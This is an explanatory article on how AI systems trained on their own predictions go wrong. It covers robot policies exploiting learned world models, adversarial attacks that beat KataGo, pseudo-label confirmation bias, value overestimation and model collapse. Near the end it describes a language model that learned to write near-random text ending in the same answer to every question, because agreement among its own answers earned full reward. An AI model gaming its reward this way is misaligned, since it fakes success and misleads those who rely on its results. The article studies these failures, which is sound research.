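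In 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. A policy that started from a general vision-language model and imitated the same recordings made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. Practice in imagination also improved Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, especially on the hardest items. For Dreamer 4's effective horizon of 333 steps, the safe-horizon formula with $\varepsilon = 1$ would require a one-step error below about 1 in 110,000 to give a guarantee, and the agent almost certainly improved without one.

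The team also had a person play inside several Minecraft world models. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the large version of another model, Oasis. When the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, it often generated large structures the player hadn't built. A policy trained in such a model could learn to place a few blocks and wait for the rest of a wall to appear. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that smooth, coherent video doesn't prove that the world it depicts stays consistent.

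Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on robot recordings, and people could steer the imagined robot to pick up objects or flip a bowl. But the researchers did not train or test a policy for a physical robot, so Dreamer 4 is not evidence about robot policies.

### How false successes mislead a robot arm

Three other groups trained robots inside learned world models in 2026. Each started from OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model that takes a camera picture and a written instruction and outputs movements, and first fine-tuned it on demonstrations of the task. For the world model, they retrained a general video generator to respond to a robot's actions.

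In *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the world model receives five pictures and the robot's next eight actions. In the paper's simulated tests, each action is seven numbers: three for the hand's movement, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. The world model then generates eight new pictures. The last four become input for the next round, together with a fixed reference picture, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

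All three groups update the policy by comparing attempts at the same task. The policy makes, say, eight imagined attempts, and each attempt's reward $R_i$ becomes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.62 and each failure −0.54. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 2.47. The larger advantage is sensible when the success is real, since a rare success is informative. But if the world model wrongly turns one failure into a success and correctly shows the other seven attempts failing, the false success gets the strongest reinforcement possible in a group of eight.

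Unmodified video generators often make such errors. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that Cosmos-Predict 2, the generator they later adapted, often showed a successful grasp when the robot's actual movements had narrowly missed. They attribute this partly to robot datasets containing mostly successful demonstrations. So they collected about 50 successes and 50 near misses for each task, and trained the world model to predict the reward along with the pictures, which forced it to distinguish the two. On test clips, its pictures showed the right outcome about 90% of the time. When it was trained without the near misses, this fell to 54–66%.

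### Three ways to limit imagined errors

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shortens the imagined episodes by starting some of them from recorded pictures taken shortly before the point where the original policy tends to fail, such as the moment of grasping. Suppose each group of eight generated pictures has a 2% chance of going wrong. A task of 220 pictures needs 28 groups, so only 57% of full-length episodes will finish without an error. If the episodes instead start five groups before the likely failure point, 90% will reach it without an error. This follows the logic of the safe horizon, but the method came from experiments and has no formal guarantee.

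The second method is to update the world model as the policy changes, which Ha and Schmidhuber had already recommended for harder tasks. In WoVR, the world model first learns from recordings of the original policy. After the policy has trained inside the world model for a while, the team records it in the target environment and uses the recordings to refine the world model. These recordings come from the environment, unlike the labels discussed in the later section on models retrained on their own outputs.

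WoVR's training curves show why the update is needed. Before the update, success in imagination can keep rising while success in the test environment lags behind. Afterwards, the two agree more closely. WoVR also tests whether it matters which policy produced the extra recordings. With 1,500 recordings of the original policy, the trained robot succeeded 75.8% of the time on two sets of simulated tasks. Another 1,000 recordings of the same policy raised this to 77.5%. In the full system, where the extra 1,000 came from the improved policy, success reached 82.5%. Removing the shortened episodes from the full system reduced it to 79.7%.

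World-VLA-Loop gives the clearest example of exploitation on a physical robot, an arm trained to push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round of training, the arm tended to move in front of the cube, where it could not push it properly, because the first world model wrongly predicted the results of that movement. A person would see at once that the arm was on the wrong side. Liu and colleagues then added recordings of this behaviour to the world model's training data and trained the policy again, starting from the original policy instead of the improved one. Success rose further, from 40% to 53% (12 to 16 successes in 30 attempts). The better world model is the likely cause, since no practice carried over from the first round, but with so few attempts the rise could also be due to chance.

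HaWMPO leaves the world model alone and reduces the reward where a prediction looks unreliable. A separate network gives each group of generated pictures a hallucination score $H$ between 0 and 1, and the policy receives

$$\hat{R} = (1 - \alpha H)\,R,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the discount. To train this network, Chen and colleagues had the world model predict what would happen in recorded attempts and compared the predictions with the recordings in four ways, including the apparent depth of the scene and the way things moved.

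They then tested the network on 50 clips, 18 of which people had judged to be hallucinated. Given one hallucinated clip and one that was not, the network gave the hallucinated one the higher score 94% of the time. Ranking by a standard measure of image quality identified the hallucinated clip only 31% of the time, worse than guessing, because the hallucinated clips often looked at least as good as the others.

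The discount is small. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the value that worked best on two of three sets of tasks, a false success with a hallucination score of 0.8 still earns 0.76, while a failure earns 0. If the false success is the only success in its group, dividing by the standard deviation to compute the advantage cancels the discount completely, and the advantage is still 2.47. The discount helps when a group contains both true and false successes. With one of each, and a hallucination score of 0.1 for the true one, the true success has an advantage of 1.86 and the false one 1.34, instead of 1.62 each. The weakness of the discount may partly explain why the third set of tasks, where hallucinations built up more, needed a much larger $\alpha$. On those tasks, the method did slightly worse at $\alpha = 0.3$ than with no discount (61.6% against 64.0%), but better at $\alpha = 1$ (66.2%).

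### Results in a second simulator

All three groups ran most of their tests in LIBERO, a hand-built simulator of a robot arm at a table. Each group trained a world model on recordings from LIBERO, trained a policy inside that world model, and then tested the policy in LIBERO itself. These tests show whether a policy has exploited its world model, but not whether it can cope with real cameras, friction or worn joints.

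| System | Tasks in LIBERO | Before | After training in imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR, one demonstration per task | 40 | 40.5% | 69.5% |
| WoVR, all demonstrations | 40 | 88.1% | 96.0% |
| World-VLA-Loop | 6 | 82.9% | 95.7% |
| HaWMPO, one demonstration per task | 3 sets | 48.7% | 63.7% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the tasks, demonstrations and amount of training differ. For example, Chen and colleagues report that HaWMPO beat WoVR by 2.8 points, but they ran WoVR without its updates to the world model. The full WoVR averaged 80.8% on the same three sets of tasks when its developers tested it.

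The WoVR results also show why researchers accept an imperfect world model. WoVR used 2,500 practice attempts in LIBERO to build a simulator, where it could then practise without limit. A conventional method given the same 2,500 attempts but no world model raised its success rate only from 40.5% to 44.6%. An earlier method, WMPO, reached 50.9% by training inside a world model less stable than WoVR's.

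Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring how much the world model's errors reduce a policy's performance. For comparison, they trained a policy in LIBERO itself, with true pictures and rewards, and it averaged 98.6%, about three points more than the one trained in imagination. The comparison is rough, because the 98.6% covers all the tasks in each set and the other figure covers only two from each. But it suggests that the loss from exploitation can be small when a task is short and the team has trained the world model on that task.

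### Results on physical robots

The next table shows the number of successful attempts on real robots. Each policy had practised in a world model trained on recordings of the same robot.

| System | Robot and tasks | Before | After training in imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR | Franka arm: banana, bread, drawer | 46 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| WoVR | Piper arm: towel, cube, tomato | 14 of 90 | 26 of 90 |
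| WoVR, stronger original policy | Piper arm: same tasks | 31 of 90 | 51 of 90 |
| World-VLA-Loop, two rounds | Franka arm: cup, cube | 12 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
| HaWMPO | G1 robot: tissue, headphones | 27 of 40 | 32 of 40 |

Success rose in every row, so what the policies learned correctly in the world models outweighed any errors they picked up there. The gain on the Franka arm is too large to be luck. HaWMPO's gain is five attempts out of 40, which could easily be chance, and Chen and colleagues call the result preliminary. The cheaper Piper arm, whose sensors and motors are less precise, gained less than the Franka. WMPO, the earlier method, barely improved it, from 14 successes to 17.

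These studies report success rates without counting errors no human would make, but Jiang and colleagues describe how their robots failed. Before training in the world model, the arm sometimes opened its gripper too early and dropped the bread, or reached the toaster and never let go. It also folded the towel but kept holding it. A person would be unlikely to make these mistakes, but the arm did not learn them from simulated feedback, because it had so far only imitated human demonstrations. Practice in the world model made most of them rarer. Unlike imitation, it penalised the arm for dropping the bread.

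The benefit depends on the world model's predictions being accurate, which becomes less likely as tasks get longer. World-VLA-Loop's generated pictures deteriorate badly after about 300 frames, so Liu and colleagues left LIBERO's long tasks out of their tests. Training with WoVR raised success on those tasks from 13.8% to 35.8% with one demonstration per task, but this was still less than half the success rate it reached on any of the shorter sets. All three groups' physical tests used a robot in a fixed place handling a few familiar objects. The companies that run robotaxis now use world models too, although a car moves through constantly changing streets, among people who react to it.

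## Go programs trained by playing themselves

When a robot learns a wrong movement inside a world model, the likely cause is the model's false predictions. Go programs have no such reality gap, because a Go simulator needs only a board and the rules, which are the same as in the real game. Yet the strongest Go programs have repeatedly lost to an attack that an amateur could have stopped.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

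### How KataGo learns

David Wu published KataGo, an open-source Go program, in 2019. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A search then tries out promising moves and replies, and the network rates each new position that the search reaches. Each of these steps is a "visit". In simplified form, the search picks at every turn the move $a$ with the highest value of

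$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

Here $P(a)$ is the probability that the network gives move $a$, $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the total number of tries across all moves, and $c$ is a constant. $Q(a)$ is the network's average winning estimate over the positions reached through $a$. The search therefore starts with moves to which the network gives a high probability and shifts towards those that lead to highly rated positions.

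In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026), Wu describes the training as a feedback loop. The network and the search together play better than the network alone, so the games they play against themselves show how a stronger player would move. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search ranked highest and the winner of each game. The better network then improves the search, and the cycle repeats. Volunteers lend their computers and had contributed more than 106 million training games by November 2026, according to the KataGo project's website.

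### An opponent trained to beat it

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker learned in much the same way as KataGo, but it played against frozen copies of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from a random network and played weak early versions of KataGo before stronger ones.

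At first, the attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on, an area with enemy stones in it doesn't count as territory. KataGo passed while a few of the attacker's stones were still in its area, and lost on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without search.

The team then barred KataGo from passing whenever that could change the result, and trained a new attacker, which found what the team calls the cyclic attack. The attacker lures KataGo into surrounding a small group of the attacker's stones with one large, ring-shaped group, then surrounds the ring from outside and eventually captures it. KataGo could escape by capturing the small group inside the ring first. An amateur would find this defence virtually every time, according to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*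 (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several members of the same team.

The attack also worked when the team removed the restriction on passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The team estimates that KataGo is already stronger than any human at a little over 128 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence.

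In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the attacker captured the ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo can keep predicting a win for many moves after its position has become hopeless.

The attacker loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Rock-paper-scissors loops like this were a known risk of self-play, but earlier research had suggested that they become rare among highly skilled players.

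Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player who loses to amateurs should win practically no games against such programs. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because its search still modeled its opponents as KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

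### Why self-play left the error uncorrected

Large rings are rare, so a network gains little by judging them correctly. In a 2023 online discussion, Wu estimated that they occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, not counting rings that are safe for other reasons. A common penalty for a forecast is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If a network is 99% sure of a win but loses, the penalty is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. Suppose this happens in one position out of 1,000, and the average penalty for ordinary positions is 0.5. Eliminating the rare error would lower the overall average by about 0.0046, slightly less than the 0.005 gained from a 1% improvement on ordinary positions.

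Self-play may also fail to expose the error when a ring does appear. Both players use the same network, so if it rates the ring as safe, neither is likely to spend many moves attacking it. The ring survives, and the result of the game seems to confirm the estimate. Tseng and colleagues similarly suspect that facing a single opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning discourages exploration. The Gigaflow driving policy also practised only with copies of itself, but those copies had different goals and driving styles.

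The search repeats the error because it relies on the same network. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 visits end before the ring is captured, in positions the network rates at 99%, and ten end afterwards, in positions it correctly rates at 1%. The average is still 98%. More visits along the losing line would lower it, but the search has to find that line first. If the capture is 20 moves away and the search considers only two options per move, there are $2^{20}$ sequences, or about a million. The network also guides which sequences the search tries, and it gives the attacking moves little chance of success.

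Wu traces the network's misjudgement of rings in particular, which rarity alone doesn't explain, to KataGo's design at the time. It was a convolutional network, in which each point on the board exchanges information mainly with its neighbours. A natural way for such a network to count liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can travel round and include the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties might then appear to have twelve, and the network would predict that it wins a race against a group with eight.

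Wu was more than 70% confident that this account was broadly right. In many of the misjudged positions, the error disappeared when Wu broke the ring but left the group inside it surrounded. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo also misjudged the rings. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on a ring with its activity on the same position after changing one stone to break the ring. The two differed strongly in a few channels of one layer, and later training on ring positions changed the same channels. These findings show that the ring itself matters, but not that the network counts liberties twice.

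Programs can also have this weakness without self-play. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), trained a convolutional network on a million games between strong human players. The network then played 720 games against Wang and colleagues' attacker, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring, and lost about 70% of them. Human games rarely contain large rings either, and Wu notes that one in a major professional game usually makes the Go news. The best-supported cause is therefore a lack of relevant examples, which self-play on its own is unlikely to supply. None of these experiments measures how much self-play adds to the problem.

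### Three defences and three new attacks

Tseng and colleagues tested whether developers could repair the weakness. They trained a new attacker against each defended program, because the program may have learned very little from a defence that stops only the old attacker.

KataGo's developers had already tried adding positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of self-play games from such positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues' attackers won 65% against the network of December 2023 and 75% against that of May 2024. Another year of added positions had not solved the problem,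 though these figures don't prove that KataGo became easier to beat, because the attackers differed.

Researchers also found a "gift attack" that doesn't involve a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, which a person would not do. It apparently predicts that it can capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

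For the second defence, the team put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, the copy played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, then the attacker trained against the improved copy. The final copy lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. But the last attacker, trained after the copy's final round, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Another attacker, which started from an early version that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack, found its own variant and won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence gave some protection. The training also made the copy weaker at ordinary play, and the original KataGo beat the final copy in 66% of games.

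The third defence tested Wu's suspicion about convolutional networks. The team trained a new program by self-play with a vision transformer, a type of network in which every point on the board can exchange information directly with every other. With 32,768 visits per move, it played about as well as the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

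| Defence | Original attacker's win rate | Win rate after renewed attack | Attacker's training compute, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | – | 10% |
| Added positions (May 2024 network) | 0% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

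The last column includes the attacker's training before the renewed attack. Wang and colleagues put the original attacker's share at 14%, but Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of the computing used to train KataGo, which lowers the share. The 467% figure is high because the transformer had little training. The extra training needed to beat it took about 73% as much computing as the transformer's own training.

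Ju and colleagues had more success with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. It lost 24% of the games from the ring positions, while their purely convolutional network lost 70%. But they tested it only against the original attacker. That attacker also did badly against all three of Tseng and colleagues' defences until it had trained against them.

Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that fits the errors in all these games. A program is not "human-robust" if an all-knowing observer could hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill who, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. None of the defended programs met this standard. To a person, the new ring attacks are small variations on the old one, and the same defence works against them all. The programs had trained on many examples but had not learned that general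 defence.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Work on KataGo's known blind spots continued through 2025, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page. In an interview that Go Magic published in March 2026 (the interview is undated and may be somewhat older), Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". Wu attributes this to the number of possible combinations, since rings differ in size, liberties and eyes, and can be part of fights among three or four groups at once. Added examples cover most cases, but some combination will always be missing.

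Wu mentions another rule of thumb that may mislead the networks. An enclosed point usually doesn't count as a real eye if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it, but in a ring-shaped group, such a point can be a real eye. This exception confuses people at first too, but they usually understand it soon after someone explains it.

In August 2026, the KataGo project began using transformer networks for self-play after finding them stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. Its announcements don't mention rings. Tseng and colleagues' experiment suggests that a transformer alone won't remove the weakness, although their transformer was small and briefly trained, and they thought a much deeper one might do better. The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to the current networks.

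### Failures that nobody is looking for

One objection is that these positions arise only when an opponent seeks them out, whereas wind and litter occur by chance. The attacker needed about a million training games and access to KataGo's network to learn its method. KataGo had been in public use for years, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before. The 97% win rate therefore measures how reliably an attacker can trigger the error, and is almost no guide to how often it would occur by chance.

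The defended programs lost few games until an attacker trained against them, and Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack. Wind, unlike an attacker, doesn't adapt to a repair, so if a car misjudges one kind of drifting bag, adding examples of that bag to its training may well be enough. Wu saw something similar in Go on a small board of 9 by 9 points, where KataGo's play against itself kept exposing flaws. A few months of extra training, partly on positions it had misjudged, made it much better, though many estimates remained doubtful.

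But rare situations occur if a system is used for long enough. A hazard that turns up by chance once in 10 million miles would have appeared about 20 times in Waymo's nearly 200 million driverless miles. Litter also varies without anyone intending it. If a driving system generalised as poorly from one bag to the next as the defended Go programs did from one ring to the next, each repair would fix the error for only some bags.

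Go programs also make errors that no opponent has tried to cause. KataGo can run on boards larger than the usual 19 by 19, but because of distribution shift, its official networks start to play nonsensically when the sides are more than about 30 points long. A person who knows the game would still make sensible moves, since the rules haven't changed.

Driving research has examples of both kinds. Sun and colleagues searched, as an attacker would, for roadside layouts that would mislead Apollo, but the objects that Autoware misidentified were positioned by chance.

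## Models retrained on their own outputs

When KataGo plays against itself, the rules determine who wins, so the program at least learns from correct results. Many other systems learn from a model's output, such as labels, estimates or text. If that output is wrong, the system is then trained on the mistake as if it were correct.

### A detector that labels its own pictures

Suppose a company trains a detector on a few thousand hand-labelled street scenes and also has a million unlabelled pictures. The detector labels these pictures, retrains on the labels it is confident about, and then repeats the process. Some of the pictures contain drifting plastic bags, which the detector sometimes labels as litter and sometimes as pedestrians.

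Let $s$ be the share of bags that it labels as pedestrians. As a simple confidence filter, suppose it checks each bag in two separate frames and keeps the label only if both answers agree. If the answers are independent, both will be "pedestrian" with probability $s^2$ and both will be "litter" with probability $(1-s)^2$. Among the bags it keeps, the share labelled as pedestrians is therefore

$$s' = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + (1-s)^2}.$$

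If the retrained detector reproduces the labels it learned from, the next round starts from $s'$. Over three rounds, a detector that starts at 60% rises to 69.2%, 83.5% and 96.2%, while one that starts at 40% falls to 30.8%, 16.5% and 3.8%. The filter causes both changes because it discards the bags on which the two answers disagreed, and those disagreements were the only sign that something was wrong.

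Real detectors won't follow this formula exactly, but it shows why the starting majority decides the direction. More rounds only take the detector further the same way. To turn it round, someone has to add information from outside. Suppose people correctly relabel a random share $c$ of the bags it keeps, which multiplies $s'$ by $1-c$. With $c$ at 10%, the detector that started at 60% still gets worse and settles at 88.5%. With $c$ at 20%, its error falls to 55%, 49%, 38%, 21% and 5% in five rounds. An error that persists has to satisfy

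$$2s^2 - (3-c)\,s + 1 = 0,$$

which has no solution once $c$ exceeds $3 - 2\sqrt{2}$, or about 17%. Above that level of correction, the error dies out from any starting point.

### Confirmation bias in image recognition

Researchers call this process confirmation bias. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes it as wrong pseudo-labels reinforcing a model's own errors, and lists several methods that filter labels by confidence to limit it. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detectors used in new kinds of scenes, explains why a filter may fail. The detector's most confident labels contain a bias from its old scenes. Retraining on those labels makes the detector more confident, so more biased labels pass the filter. Many systems use a slowly changing copy of the model to produce the labels, which, according to the review, slows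 this process but does not stop it.

The standard experiment is in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019). A network received the true labels of only 500 or 4,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It labeled the rest itself and updated those labels after each pass through the data. The team then tried two safeguards. One put at least 16 true labels into every batch of 100 pictures, which would otherwise contain about one when only 500 pictures had true labels. The other, called mixup, blended pairs of pictures and their labels, which makes a network less confident.

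| Safeguard | Error with 500 true labels | Error with 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| 16 true labels per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

Networks trained on the true labels alone had error rates of 43.64% with 500 labels and 19.26% with 4,000. Adding self-made labels without safeguards seems to have hurt the network with 500 true labels and helped the one with 4,000, broadly in line with the formula for the bags. The comparison is rough because the networks without self-made labels had some extra training aids and were tested on different pictures. With both safeguards, self-training clearly helped in both cases.

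Choosing how strict to make the filter is still a practical problem. *CW-BASS v2* (2026) compares a strict rule with looser, adaptive ones for networks that outline objects in pictures. In runs with small batches, networks trained with the looser rules performed best within the first five passes through the data, then got steeply worse. The paper uses these runs only as evidence of the direction of the effect. In its main comparison, the strict rule did better on average, although one of its three runs did no better than the looser rules.

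But a strict filter can leave a network with little new to learn, as *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) found with photographs of the sky. With a confidence threshold of 95%, about 95–98% of the accepted labels were correct, but most belonged to pictures that the network could already classify, so it learned little from them. In our detector's case, a strict filter accepts a bag that strongly resembles a pedestrian but rejects an ambiguous bag, from which the detector could learn more.

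### Value estimates that build on their own errors

Many reinforcement-learning agents estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward they can expect after taking it. In Q-learning, a method from 1989, the agent moves its estimate towards a target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(a),$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received, $\gamma$ again discounts later rewards, and $Q(a)$ is its own estimate for action $a$ in the next situation. The target is partly a pseudo-label. Like the estimate for the best-looking policy in a world model, it tends to be too high, because the maximum favours overestimates.

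*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that if $m$ actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the highest estimate is too high by $\epsilon(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average. With ten actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the excess is 0.082. Even this small excess can grow, because each inflated estimate becomes part of the target for the step before it. Suppose every reward is zero, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and new errors of the same size arise in each round. The estimates then climb towards $0.082 \times 0.99/0.01 \approx 8.1$, although the true value of every action is 0.

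Van Hasselt and his co-authors tested DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen, and found that it overestimated future reward in all 49 games. In two of them, *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, its scores fell when its estimates rose sharply. In their fix, Double DQN, the current network selects the best action and an older copy estimates that action's value. This raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human player's.

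An older copy of a network still shares many of its errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN, which uses such a copy to check its estimates, still overestimates the value of actions. They trained two sets of estimates on different samples of experience and used each to check the other, although the two shared most of the network. This reduced the overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 games.

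An agent that overrates an action can discover the error by trying the action and receiving less reward than it expected, but not if it learns only from recordings. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), Fujimoto, Meger and Precup demonstrated the difference with a simulated hopping robot. Two agents learned from the same experience with the same algorithm, but only one of them chose any of the actions. The other did much worse in every trial. When an agent learned from recordings of an expert, it soon preferred actions that the expert had never taken, because no data contradicted its high estimates of them.

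The team's solution was to restrict the agent to actions similar to the recorded ones. Dreamer 4's penalty for straying from the human players' policy has the same purpose. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) repeated the test on Atari games. The existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had collected the data, and a version of the restricted method did best. A driving agent that learns from recordings could likewise overrate a swerve that no recorded driver attempted, and nothing would correct the error until the agent drove on the road.

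### Small errors in a copied driving policy

The actions of a policy that imitates recorded drivers determine what it encounters next, even though it doesn't train on its own outputs. If it drifts half a metre to the left, the camera shows a view that is rare in recordings of careful drivers, and another error becomes more likely. Dean Pomerleau's team noticed this in the late 1980s with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van. Its human teachers never strayed far from the middle of the road, so the network had no examples of how to return.

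In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a limit on the damage. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability of an error per step in situations the expert visits, and let the task last $T$ steps. In the worst case, the first error takes the policy somewhere so unfamiliar that every remaining step goes wrong too. An error at step $t$ then leads to about $T-t$ bad steps, so the expected total is roughly $\epsilon T^2/2$. Their general bound is $\epsilon T^2$. If a car makes ten decisions per second and errs once in 1,000 decisions, ten seconds of driving would contain 0.1 bad steps on average if it recovered at once, but about 5 if it never recovered. Without recovery, doubling the length of the drive would roughly quadruple the number of bad steps.

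A year later, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a remedy called DAgger. The learner drives, an expert gives the right action for each situation the learner gets into, and the learner retrains on all the examples collected. The worst-case total error then grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$, provided the expert could recover quickly from a single error. (The blind-spot researchers collected similar corrections but used them to predict errors.) But people find it hard to say how they would steer when they aren't controlling the car. The self-play student described earlier avoids this problem because its teacher is a program.

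Dylan Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that plain imitation need not get worse on longer tasks if training uses a suitable measure of error and the total reward stays within a fixed range. But Max Simchowitz and colleagues proved in 2025 that for continuous actions, such as steering angles, the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where small disturbances die out.

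### Model collapse

Errors can also accumulate even when no wrong answer is in the majority. Suppose 1 in 1,000 street pictures contains a drifting bag, and an image generator learns from 1,000 pictures made by its predecessor. The chance that none of them contains a bag is $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$. If that happens, the new generator will have no examples of drifting bags, and neither will its successors. Common objects are unlikely to disappear this way, so each generation loses mainly the rare cases.

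In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this loss model collapse in the journal *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When the team kept a tenth of the original text in each round, the models deteriorated much less.

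The result depends on discarding the real data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, kept all the earlier data and added each generation's output to it. For a simple type of model, they proved that this keeps the error below about 1.64 times that of the first generation, while replacing the old data lets it keep growing. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers were using eight different definitions of model collapse and that the most alarming forecasts assumed unrealistic conditions. In an analysis by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, however, mixing even a small fixed share of synthetic data with real data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

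### Language models that vote on their own answers

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on questions without supplying the answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), a model attempts each mathematics problem 32 times. The method treats the most common answer as correct (the pseudo-label) and gives every attempt that reached it a reward of 1.

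He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved that the most common answer takes over, even without an absolute majority, if it remains the most common throughout. If $p$ is its probability, one round of training raises its odds, $p/(1-p)$, by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for changing the model. For example, if a wrong answer starts at 40%, the right one starts at 35%, and $\beta$ is 1, the wrong answer can rise to 64%, 83% and 93% after one, two and three rounds.

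The team also trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confident answers. In 22 cases, the model became surer of the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Performance on new problems can still improve a great deal. Shafayat and colleagues roughly doubled their model's accuracy on competition problems, and on two of three training sets it did about as well as a model trained with the true answers. On the third set, accuracy peaked after 400–600 training steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question, which earned full reward because all its attempts agreed. A person who had just solved many of these problems would not start doing this.

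The method works even though it strengthens wrong answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to how training combines many questions. Each update adds up the adjustments from a whole batch, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answer. Wrong labels that push in unrelated directions mostly cancel out, while correct labels push the model towards generally better reasoning. Across five models, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within the margin of error.

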